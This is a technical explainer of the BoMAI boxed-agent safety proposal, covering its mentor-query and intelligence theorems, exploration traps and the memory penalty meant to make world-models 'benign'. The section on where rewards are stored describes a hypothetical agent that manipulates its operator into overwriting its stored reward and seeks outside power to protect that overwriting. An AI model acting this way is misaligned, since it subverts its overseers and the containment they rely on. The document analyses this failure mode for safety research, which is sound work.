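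The argument so far concerns what the agent expects, averaged over everything it considers possible. The mentor's true policy and the true environment are together one of those possibilities, with weight $w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)$ in the average. Dividing by that weight gives an upper bound for the real world.

In the example with two equally likely models and a known mentor, the entropy is one bit, the true model has a weight of 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.5, so the limit is 1. On average, the probability of calling the mentor can therefore be 0.1 or more in at most 100 episodes, since each such episode adds at least 0.01 to the sum.

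For a realistic world, the limit is too loose to use for planning. If the true world-model had a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the limit would be more than $10^{300}$ times the entropy of the prior, even if the mentor's policy were known. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that it is.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of mentor episodes either. If the probability of calling the mentor in episode $i$ were $1/i$, the squares of the probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of calls, which is the sum of the probabilities, would be infinite. The calls would still become rare, with about 14 expected in the first million episodes and 21 in the first billion. A probability of $1/i^{0.6}$ is also consistent with the theorem and gives more than 600 expected calls in the first million.

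In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "essentially" means that the expected probability falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$, while in the conference version they claim this of the probability itself. Neither claim strictly follows, because the theorem allows the probability to jump back up in episodes that are further and further apart. Suppose the probability is $1/k$ in episode $2^k$ and zero in all others. The squares have a finite sum, as the theorem requires, but in episode 1,048,576 the probability is 0.05, about fifty times $1/\sqrt{i}$. A mentor could therefore go a very long time without a call and still be needed again. Cohen and colleagues do acknowledge in the 2021 paper that the decline isn't uniform.

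### From accurate predictions to the mentor's level of reward

Theorem 2 is about what would happen if the mentor took over. As the number of episodes grows, the predictions of BoMAI's chosen model for such an episode approach the true probabilities:

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\max_{\bar h_i}\left|P^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i})-P^{\pi^h}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i})\right|=0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

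The maximum is over every course $\bar h_i$ the episode could take, so the predictions have to be right about all of them.

The proof starts by supposing that the chosen model and the truth differ by at least $\varepsilon$ on one possible course of a mentor episode. If the episode took that course, the agent's weights would have to shift noticeably, so the agent expects to learn something by calling the mentor. The probability of a call is then at least a certain positive value. By Theorem 1, the probability can be that high only finitely many times, so errors of that size must eventually stop.

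For this to work, the true hypothesis has to keep some weight. Otherwise the agent could rule out the truth through bad luck and see nothing left to learn. Cohen and his co-authors show in a lemma that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the truth never sinks below some positive number $z$. The guaranteed gain is then at least

$$\tfrac12\,z^3\,\varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

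in natural units. With $z=0.5$ and an error of 0.1, this comes to only about 0.00002 bits. The true gain will often be much larger, but a small expected gain doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate. The agent can't calculate how large its error might be, because it would need to know $z$, and for that it would need to know which hypothesis is true.

Theorem 3 extends this claim to episodes in which BoMAI follows its own plan. It builds on Hutter's 2009 result on sequence prediction, which shows that the predictions of the most probable hypothesis converge on the truth if the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight. Cohen and his co-authors apply this result to an imagined outside observer who predicts BoMAI's whole history, including the episodes with the mentor. Once the probability of calling the mentor is below one half, BoMAI follows its own plan most of the time, so its error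 in predicting its own episodes is at most twice the observer's error and vanishes as the observer's error does.

Theorem 4 combines these results into a claim about reward:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\right]\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

BoMAI's actual policy, $\pi^B$, includes its calls to the mentor. For any margin, however small, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

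Suppose the mentor would earn a reward of 7 in the coming episode, and the agent's model now lets it estimate the value of both the mentor's policy and its own plan to within 0.05. The agent then estimates that the mentor's policy is worth at least 6.95. Its own plan has an estimate at least as high, because the agent chose the plan with the highest estimate and the mentor's policy was one of the candidates. The plan's true value is therefore at least 6.90. As the errors shrink to zero, so does the amount by which the agent could fall short of the mentor.

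The theorem compares BoMAI with a mentor who takes over after whatever has already happened, not with one who has been in charge since the first episode. If one of BoMAI's early mistakes left the operators permanently suspicious and stingy with rewards, the mentor would face the same operators, and BoMAI could satisfy the theorem with very little reward.

### The truth has to be among the hypotheses

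All four theorems depend on the Prior Support Assumption, which requires the agent to assign a prior weight above zero to both the true world-model and the mentor's true policy.

One way to meet this condition is to include every computable function in both sets. Cohen and colleagues consider it a "very weak assumption" that the world is stochastically computable, meaning that a program with a supply of random bits could generate it. The mentor's choices have to be computable too. Many researchers would grant both assumptions, but they are claims about physics and people that mathematics can't establish.

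The entropy of the prior also has to be finite, which doesn't follow from the weights adding up to one. Infinitely many hypotheses with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have an entropy of two bits. Weights proportional to $1/(n\log^2 n)$ fall much more slowly. Their sum is still finite, but their entropy is infinite, so the argument for Theorem 1 fails. The 2020 paper requires finite entropy and leaves part of the prior unspecified. The 2021 paper specifies the whole prior, which includes a penalty on memory use, and proves that its entropy is finite.

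If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, it can become confident and wrong. Suppose the operator rewards the mentor's answer with probability 0.6, but the agent has only two world-models, which put that probability at 0.9 and 0.1. Each reward multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 model by nine, and each missing reward divides them by nine. Rewards are more common, so the agent becomes almost certain of the 0.9 model. Its expected information gain falls to zero and it stops calling the mentor, although its prediction stays 0.3 too high. The agent decides whether to call the mentor based on whether it expects to change its mind, which is a good guide to its accuracy only if one of its hypotheses is right.

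Covering every possibility makes the agent impossible to build. According to Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many other world-models. They call the design "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an exhaustive game-search method that long predates practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope that once people can approximate general intelligence efficiently, they can carry over the features that make BoMAI unambitious. But an efficient version would probably leave out most hypotheses, so it would need a new argument for when it can safely stop asking for help.

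### What "human-level intelligence" means here

Cohen and his co-authors call Theorem 4 the Human-Level Intelligence theorem. They reason that it holds whatever tasks earn the reward, so an agent that satisfies it "could be called an AGI". The theorem is indeed this general, because its proof assumes nothing about the kind of problem the operator sets, as long as the exchange fits into an episode of text.

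But the theorem doesn't guarantee human-level performance, because the mentor can be anyone, or anything with a policy among the agent's hypotheses. If the mentor typed random letters, BoMAI would only need to earn as much reward as random letters do to satisfy the theorem. If the mentor were an excellent chemist, BoMAI would eventually earn at least as much as that chemist on the tasks that operators actually set in that room. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a very similar result for a related agent and called it "Mentor-Level Reward Acquisition", which is a better name for BoMAI's theorem too.

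The theorem is also about reward, so it covers the quality of the work only as far as the operator can judge it. It sets no limit on how long BoMAI will take to match the mentor's performance.

Cohen and his co-authors also anticipate the objection that building this artificial general intelligence requires a general intelligence to begin with, since a human mentor is part of BoMAI. They answer with Theorem 1. Since each copy of BoMAI needs the mentor less and less, many copies could share one mentor. Once people are satisfied with the agent's work, they could also dismiss the mentor, but they would lose any guarantee that the agent will keep improving. This is a reasonable answer for the long run, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the mentor's time the agent needs before then.

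Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that BoMAI's reward would be "vastly superhuman". This goes well beyond the theorem, and they label it as speculation. They argue that BoMAI draws the best possible conclusions from its observations, whereas people miss most of what they could learn from theirs. If the operator gave it enough data relevant to cancer, BoMAI would learn a model that predicts the effects of treatments, and it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the disease.

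This is plausible for an agent with unlimited computing power, but Theorems 2 and 3 don't directly support it. They guarantee accurate predictions about what the mentor would do and what BoMAI does, but a groundbreaking proposal is something neither has tried. BoMAI will try a new idea if its model wrongly predicts a high reward, and the result will correct the model. But if the model wrongly predicts a low reward, BoMAI will never try the idea, and if the mentor doesn't either, nothing will correct the error. So BoMAI could stay at the mentor's level forever without violating any of the theorems.

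### Why the agent does not explore by itself

An agent that tried everything for itself would not have this blind spot. Researchers have designed agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as any agent could from their current position. Such agents need more than the occasional random actions common in simpler settings, because random actions can miss features of the environment that appear less and less often.

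One of these agents, Inq, is the forerunner of BoMAI. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, describes how Inq explores based on expected information gain, and uses the same kind of entropy argument to show that the probability of exploring goes to zero. But Inq has no mentor, and when it explores, it follows the policy it expects to learn the most from.

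Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, so that the agent can get from any state to any other and recover from every mistake. In the later paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and assume instead that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that yields near-maximum reward from then on. They prove that an asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

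The central step is the Try Everything Lemma. It applies to strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero. If a recognizable situation keeps coming up, such an agent will follow any given computable policy in that situation, for any given number of timesteps, infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent has pressed a red button five times and never presses it again. A second environment could be identical to the real one, except that the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never presses the button again, it can never tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it would therefore also stop after five presses and miss the maximum reward forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do. So it must press the button a sixth time, and the same argument applies to every later press.

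If a policy has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries, and it will keep trying. It can escape only if its destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some point on it has no recognizable opportunity to cause it. The paper calls this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself. Even a pen gives a person that capacity, according to a footnote. The paper proves a slightly weaker version of this result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which only have to approach the optimum on average over time.

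This isn't a failure by the standard of optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. So once the agent has fallen into a trap where nothing helps, it is acting optimally. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle questions like whether it could fly if it jumped from high enough. One of the paper's authors wondered this about himself as a child, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

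The theorem doesn't apply to BoMAI, because BoMAI doesn't explore by itself and isn't asymptotically optimal. But it shows the problem with giving BoMAI that kind of curiosity. The policies in the lemma include the behaviour of every computable AI design, including those that seek power. The agent's text reaches an operator who will later leave the room, and the argument that BoMAI has no use for outside power applies only when it chooses its text to get reward.

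Designers could also let the agent stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile, as AIXI may do. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step by taking action 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 at first and may start giving 1 at some unknown time, or never. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to "never". Trying action 1 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, one more try would lower it from 0.5 to at most about 0.46, so a Bayesian agent stops trying it. If action 1 starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out. Stopping is sensible given the agent's beliefs, but an agent that stops exploring has no general guarantee of performing well, or even as well as a competent person.

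Leaving exploration to a mentor avoids both outcomes but sets a lower target. The agent needs to discover only what the mentor's behaviour would reveal, and the mentor can avoid obvious dangers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that a mentor may never take some dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor wouldn't recognize them as dangerous. A supervisor who only vetoed the agent's choices might let such a sequence through, which is a reason to have the mentor choose the actions. This approach depends on a trustworthy mentor, and the paper recommends a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

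The same authors tested the idea with Mentee, a relative of BoMAI that takes into account rewards beyond the current episode and decides at every timestep whether to defer to its mentor. They ran an approximate version in a simulated grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step afterward. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor while deferring to it in about 6.7% of steps. Mentee also got more reward than Inq and two other agents that explored by themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

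The experiment shows that the method can work in a small grid world that suits it. The mentor was easy to beat because it avoided traps but did not try to collect rewards. It also knew in advance about the one danger in the grid, whereas real mentors would have to recognize dangers for themselves.

Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own plan, it may generalize badly and end up in a disaster that its mentor would have avoided. BoMAI faces the same risk whenever its model wrongly predicts a high reward for something that neither BoMAI nor its mentor has done.

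## Why accurate predictions are not enough, and the memory penalty that is added

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI plans with a learned model, so outside power has to be useless in that model too. Theorem 3 does not guarantee this, even though it implies that the model's predictions about BoMAI's own episodes eventually become accurate. Two models can predict every reward BoMAI ever receives equally well and still differ in what they predict it would receive if it acted differently. In one of them, interfering with the outside world may increase BoMAI's reward.

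### Where the computer keeps the reward

In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues point out that an episode's rewards, though decided by the time the door opens, are stored in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". The computer stores each reward the operator types, and the learning algorithm reads it from memory later, so someone could change the number in between.

The agent can model its reward in two ways. In one model, Entered, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, Stored, it is the number in memory when the next episode begins. If nobody alters the memory, the two numbers are the same.

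Suppose the operator asks for a research proposal and gives a single reward at the end of the episode. A good proposal would earn 0.7. The agent could instead write a strange text that would earn only 0.2 but has a 90% chance of leading the operator, after leaving the room, to start a process that overwrites the stored reward with 1. Under Entered, the strange text has an expected reward of 0.2, so the agent writes the proposal. Under Stored, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the agent writes the strange text. Even though the room works perfectly, an agent that plans with Stored has a motive to seek power, because power could make the overwriting more likely. For instance, it might get the operator to remove anyone who could prevent the overwriting.

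The problem is easy to miss. Cohen wrote in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took him months to notice this kind of model.

### Why experience does not separate the models

As long as nobody alters the memory, Entered and Stored assign the same probability to every reward, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. If Stored starts with twice the weight of Entered, it will still have twice the weight after a million episodes. BoMAI plans only with the model that has the most weight, so it would never plan with Entered.

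The two models differ only off-policy, that is, in their predictions about actions the agent does not take. Theorems 2 and 3 don't cover text that neither BoMAI nor its mentor would write. If the mentor would never try to have the memory altered, calling on the mentor can't show what would happen if someone tried.

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009), which provides the mathematics behind Theorem 3, proved that the most probable model's predictions converge on the truth, but not that this model will ever be the true one. Which model is most probable may keep changing forever, as long as the models' predictions become indistinguishable.

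One commenter on the forum argued that the agent would nevertheless eventually stop trying to tamper with its memory. Whenever it acts on Stored, the two models make different predictions about something that really happens, and the model that is wrong loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so from some episode onward the agent no longer acts on a false incentive to tamper. The commenter concluded that a theorem about the limit needs no special treatment of memory.

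Cohen answered that he wanted a result that doesn't depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. Without special treatment of memory, the agent would learn by trial and error, "applied to unsafe policies". The exchange was about the early version of the design, but Cohen's answer also applies to the published one. So does the commenter's argument, because Theorem 3 holds for any prior that meets its conditions.

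Trial and error would also mislead the agent if the tampering worked, because the learning algorithm would read the altered number and the history would then favour Stored. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer, which they consider common to all results in computer science. This assumption makes the theorem cleaner, but it also means that the prior has to determine which of the two models the agent chooses.

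### A machine with two kinds of memory

Stored has to predict events outside the room to predict the reward, whereas Entered has to predict only what the operator will type. Cohen and his co-authors use this difference by choosing a prior that penalizes a model for the memory it needs while producing an episode's rewards.

To measure this memory, they define each world-model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a finite set of rules reads and writes symbols on tapes. Their machine has five tapes:

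- The action tape lists the agent's actions in order.
- The noise tape supplies endless random bits.
- The output tape receives the predicted observations and rewards.
- One work tape has only $\ell$ cells, each of which holds one bit.
- The other work tape has no limit.

Because of the random bits, the same actions can lead to different outputs. If the machine writes a reward of 1 for three quarters of all possible noise tapes, the model gives that reward a probability of 0.75.

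The machine alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has to work with its $\ell$ cells. After $m$ actions, which make up one episode, it enters the inter-episode phase. There it can use the unlimited tape for any number of steps, but it can't write any output. When it reads the next action, the next episode phase begins.

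Before episode 6 starts, Entered uses the unlimited tape to compute what the operator has been doing since episode 5. The operator might have slept badly and read an article about the agent's last proposal, for example. Entered then copies a description of the room, including the operator, onto the tape with $\ell$ cells, and updates only the room during the episode. Life outside goes on, but it can't affect the room while the door is closed, so Entered can compute those outside events afterwards. Cohen and colleagues describe such a model as treating the outside world as "frozen" during an episode, and an agent that believes this has no reason to interfere with the outside world.

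Stored has to do this work during the episode phase, because it must write the final reward before that phase ends. That reward depends on whether the operator will set off the process after leaving, whether anyone will stop it, and what number will end up in memory. Stored has to compute all of this on the limited tape, which also holds its description of the room.

An accurate model can postpone its calculations because the room is sealed. If the operator could hear the street through the wall, an accurate model would have to simulate the street during the episode, and a model like Stored would exceed its memory use by a smaller amount.

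Both work tapes are necessary for the true world-model to be among the agent's hypotheses. A room has a finite number of possible states, so a finite tape can describe what happens inside it. But what the operator brings in from outside can depend on the whole history of the world, so the machine needs unlimited memory between episodes.

### The size of the penalty

In the 2020 paper, the prior weight of a world-model falls with the number of cells it needs:

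$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Here $\nu_k^{<\ell}$ is the model that the $k$-th Turing machine computes with $\ell$ cells. Each additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$, which the designers choose. The weight also depends on the machine's rules, but the 2020 paper doesn't specify how. In an update to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called this prior "totally different, and much better" than the earlier ones.

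A machine can also store information without using a tape. At each step it is in one of a finite number of internal states, and it can remember something by which state it is in. Doubling the number of states is as good as adding a cell, so a machine with 1,024 times as many states can remember ten more bits during an episode. The 2021 version includes this hidden memory in the penalty:

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\propto\frac{1}{S_k^{2}\,N_{S_k}}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S_k}$$

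$S_k$ is the number of states of machine $k$, and $N_{S_k}$ is the number of machines with that many states. Dividing by $N_{S_k}$ shares the weight equally among those machines, and dividing by $S_k^2$ gives more weight to machines with fewer states.

Suppose, for illustration, that Entered needs 1,000 cells and Stored needs 1,010, but Stored's program is 20 bits shorter. Under a prior based on program length, like AIXI's, this would give Stored an advantage of $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. The table combines that advantage with the penalty for Stored's ten extra cells.

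| β | Penalty on Stored for ten extra cells | Prior odds after the 20-bit head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1/1,000 | about 1,000 to 1 for Stored |
| 0.25 | about 1/1,000,000 | even |
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | about 10¹⁴ to 1 for Entered |

With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty is too weak and BoMAI ranks Stored above Entered, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 puts Entered far ahead. The published prior measures a program's complexity by its number of states instead of its length in bits, but the trade-off is the same.

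The right value of $\beta$ depends on how much extra memory Stored needs. With only one extra cell, $\beta$ would have to be below about one in a million to cancel the same head start. With no extra memory, no value of $\beta$ would cancel it.

A severe penalty also reduces the weight of the true model. With $\beta=0.01$, a model that needs 1,000 cells starts with $10^{1980}$ times less weight than a crude model that needs ten, other things being equal. BoMAI will plan with the crude model until the evidence makes up that difference. The theorems about BoMAI's intelligence hold for every $\beta$ above zero, because the true model always keeps some weight, but BoMAI can take much longer to become competent when $\beta$ is smaller.

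### What makes a world-model benign

The penalty is supposed to exclude models in which the agent can get more reward by influencing the outside world during an episode. These models are hard to define. Cohen and colleagues point out a "type-error" in the natural definition, which says that a model is safe if its rewards are not caused by outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. A model's output is a number that a computation produces, and no event in the real world causes it. A model also doesn't have to contain anything that a person would recognize as a room, an operator or a cause.

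To solve this problem, the paper compares the model's rewards with a feature of the real world that behaves the same way, and examines what causes that feature.

A *real-world feature* $F$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, though it may be undefined for some of them. Examples are the reward that the operator last entered and the share of a city's street lamps that are on. Cohen and his co-authors leave the question of what a state of the world is to metaphysics. A feature is *properly timed* if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever actions the agent takes. Its first value after action $j$ of episode $i$ is $F_{(i,j)}$.

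A world-model $\nu$ *models* a properly timed feature $F$ if its rewards have exactly the same probabilities as that feature:

$$\Pr\left(F_{(i,j)}=x\mid\alpha_{\le(i,j)}\right)=\nu\left(r_{(i,j)}=x\mid\alpha_{\le(i,j)}\right)$$

This has to hold for every value $x$, every timestep and every sequence of actions $\alpha$, including sequences that nobody will ever try. If it does, maximizing reward in the model is the same as maximizing $F$ in the real world.

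A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature $F$ whose value $F_{(i,j)}$ does not causally depend on any outside event that the actions of episode $i$ influence.

Entered is benign because it models the number that the operator types, which the agent's actions can affect only through what happens in the room. Stored is non-benign because it models the number in memory just before the agent's next action. Within an episode, this is still the number the operator typed. But after the last action of an episode, the door opens before the next action, so someone outside may have changed the number by then, perhaps because of what the agent wrote.

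The definition of "benign" allows rewards to depend on the outside world. The proposal from episode 5 might win the operator a promotion, which makes them more generous in episode 6. A model of episode 6 can include this and still be benign, because nothing the agent does in episode 6 can affect the promotion.

A benign model can also be false. In a third model, the reward might be how broadly the operator smiles while sitting at the screen. An agent that planned with this model would try to make the operator smile and might do its task badly, but it would have no reason to affect the outside world during the episode.

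A model can fail to be benign for reasons other than tampering. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues note that such a model may depend on the outside world or "may not model anything recognizable at all". The definition of benign requires an exact match under every sequence of actions, so a model can count as non-benign just because it is wrong about actions that nobody takes.

These definitions are less mathematical than the rest of the proof. Cohen and his co-authors admit that defining a properly timed feature with mathematical precision would be an enormous project, but say they only need this to be possible in principle.

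### A strict standard of accuracy

The safety proof also needs a definition of an accurate model. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of predictions, $P$ and $Q$, which Hutter defines as the largest disagreement about any event:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_A\left|P[A]-Q[A]\right|$$

The events $A$ include anything that could happen over the infinite future, given the history so far. A world-model is *ε-accurate on-policy after episode i* if this distance between its predictions and the truth is at most $\varepsilon$, given the policy the agent follows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probabilities the model assigns to events can't be off by more than one percentage point, whether the events concern the next reward, the average reward over the next billion episodes, or whether the operator will ever type a certain word.

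Being close in total variation over the whole future is much stricter than being nearly right about each episode. Suppose the operator rewards each answer with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and a model differs only in putting the probability at 0.501. Its error on any one answer is 0.001. But in the long run, the share of rewarded answers will settle at 0.5, not the 0.501 that the model predicts. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to the share settling above 0.5005, when the true probability is 0. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is 1, the largest possible.

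Hutter's theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, BoMAI's chosen model is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode onward. This strict standard of accuracy also makes the safety proof easier, because the proof needs an assumption only about the few models that meet it.

### Lemma 1: memory-hungry models eventually drop out

Lemma 1, which became Lemma 4 in the 2021 paper, is about the memory that BoMAI's chosen model needs during an episode:

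$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\ \inf_\pi\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le\mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right]=1$$

$\mathrm{Space}$ stands for that memory, and $\mu$ is a perfectly accurate world-model. By setting $\beta$ small enough, the designers can make it as likely as they want that, from some episode onward, BoMAI never chooses a model that uses more memory than $\mu$.

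The proof combines all the models that need more memory than the true model $\mu$ into a single mixture, their weighted average. The mixture's weight is the sum of their weights, so if BoMAI chooses one of these models, the mixture must by then weigh at least as much as $\mu$. If the prior weight of $\mu$ is more than $c$ times that of the mixture, this can happen only if the mixture assigned the observed history a probability more than $c$ times as high as $\mu$ did.

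This can happen by luck, but not often. After a run of heads, the claim that a fair coin favours heads will look better than the truth, but long runs are rare. Cohen and colleagues use a general result from Hutter that the probability that the rival's advantage reaches $c$ infinitely often is at most $1/c$. Every model in the rival group has a larger memory penalty than $\mu$, so as $\beta$ shrinks, $c$ grows without limit and the probability of failure goes to zero.

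The lemma covers the worst case over all policies $\pi$ because changing $\beta$ changes which model BoMAI chooses, and therefore how it acts. A result for one fixed policy would not necessarily apply to BoMAI with a smaller $\beta$.

### The assumption and the theorem

Lemma 1 limits memory use but doesn't show that a model is benign. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with the Space Requirements Assumption. They assume that, for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, for every episode $i$, every non-benign world-model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ needs more space than $\mu$.

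Cohen and colleagues reason that any sufficiently accurate model has to describe the room, so a model that also describes events outside the room during the episode needs extra memory. This is plausible for Stored, but less obvious for the odd models that match nothing recognizable, which the assumption also covers. They don't prove the assumption, and their evidence for it is preliminary.

Theorem 5, Eventual Benignity, follows from the assumption and the lemma:

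$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\right]=1$$

For the proof, fix an $\varepsilon$ small enough for the assumption to hold and consider four events:

- $W$: from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model is ε-accurate. By Hutter's theorem, this has probability 1.
- $X$: every non-benign model that is ε-accurate needs more memory than $\mu$. By the Space Requirements Assumption, this also has probability 1.
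- $Y$: from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model needs no more memory than $\mu$. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.
- $Z$: from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model is benign.

Suppose $W$, $X$ and $Y$ happen but $Z$ does not. Then BoMAI chooses non-benign models infinitely often. Take one that it chooses late enough for the guarantees in $W$ and $Y$ to apply. By $W$, this model is ε-accurate, so by $X$ it needs more memory than $\mu$. But by $Y$ it needs no more than $\mu$, which is a contradiction. So whenever $W$, $X$ and $Y$ happen, $Z$ happens too. Since $W$ and $X$ are certain, $Z$ is at least as probable as $Y$.

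For example, if BoMAI's model is ε-accurate from episode 4,000 and stays within the memory limit from episode 9,000, then every model it chooses after episode 9,000 is benign. An agent that plans with a benign model maximizes something its actions can't affect through the outside world, so it has no instrumental reason to shape that world. Cohen and colleagues therefore call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious, given a sufficiently extreme space penalty".

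The proof is short, and the fourth event follows from the other three by simple logic. The proof depends mostly on the Space Requirements Assumption, because without it a model could be accurate and use little memory but still be non-benign.

### What the limits leave open

The order of the two limits in Theorem 5 matters. The designers first choose an acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$. For every $\delta$ above zero, there is a threshold for $\beta$. Any agent whose $\beta$ is positive but below that threshold will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, eventually choose only benign models. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single agent will become unambitious. Setting $\beta$ to zero wouldn't guarantee this either, because it would remove every model that needs memory, including the true one.

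The theorem also doesn't give the threshold. Suppose that each model's weight is its program's share of the total times $\beta^{\ell}$, and that the true model's program has a share of $2^{-20}$. For a failure probability of 1%, the proof of Lemma 1 requires the true model to start with 100 times the combined weight of all the models that need more cells. This holds if $\beta$ is below about $9.5\times10^{-9}$. If the program's share is $2^{-1000}$, the limit falls to about $10^{-303}$. The number of cells in the true model cancels out, but the threshold still depends on its program's share, and nobody knows what that program is.

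These values are far smaller than the 0.01 that was enough to defeat Stored in the table, because the lemma has to exclude every model that needs even one extra cell. A larger $\beta$ might be safe in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Good behaviour during testing would not show that the penalty was severe enough. If $\beta$ were too large and BoMAI planned with Stored, it would behave just as it would with Entered until it found a tampering plan that looked worthwhile.

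Choosing $\beta$ doesn't tell the designers when BoMAI will become unambitious. That episode, $i_0$, can differ from one run to another, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it. Hutter gives an example of why there can't be a general limit for predictions about an unlimited future. Suppose one hypothesis predicts ones forever, and another predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros forever. If the second is true, the evidence can't refute the first until the zeros begin, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

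Theorem 5 doesn't imply that the agent is unambitious before $i_0$. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still have acted on a non-benign model for a thousand episodes first. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't become unambitious with probability $1-\delta$ by accident, which suggests that everything is "conspiring" to make it unambitious for its entire lifetime. They offer this as an intuition, and it may be right.

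In the forum discussion of the early version, Cohen considered whether the mentor could take all the episodes during this dangerous period. He distinguished the time after which models that exploit memory are excluded from the time after which the model is accurate about the agent's own actions. The mentor could act until the first of these, he wrote, but this would delay the second, because the agent's predictions about its own policy aren't tested until it acts. When the agent took over from the mentor, its model could therefore still be non-benign for a while, but only if it was also inaccurate. Cohen compared this to a self-driving car that is dangerous only if it is confused.

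The published proof has the same structure. Once BoMAI's model stays within the memory limit, the Space Requirements Assumption implies that it can't be both non-benign and ε-accurate. But a model can fail to be ε-accurate without being confused in any ordinary sense. The model that put the chance of a reward at 0.501 instead of 0.5 failed completely, and an agent with errors that small could still be very good at carrying out a plan.

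## Objections to the proof and the replies

Theorem 5 depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which Cohen and his co-authors don't prove. Much of the criticism comes from the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in early 2019, before that assumption existed and when the prior penalized world-models for computing time instead of memory. Some of those objections no longer apply, and others apply in a new form.

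### Evidence from simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They consulted its public leaderboard on 3 September 2019. For each task, they considered the agents that used a neural network and performed above the median, and picked the one that used the least memory. Their proxy for memory was the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and their proxy for the size of the environment was the number of variables in its state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because this number means little there. Ten environments remained:

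| Environment | State dimension | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments do tend to have wider networks, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9. But the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same state dimension and their network widths differ by a factor of four, so something other than size also matters. Each width is also one programmer's choice and may be far more than the task requires.

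The networks also serve a different purpose from a world-model. Several of the programs have file names that refer to deep Q-learning or similar methods, which learn the value of actions without learning to predict the environment.

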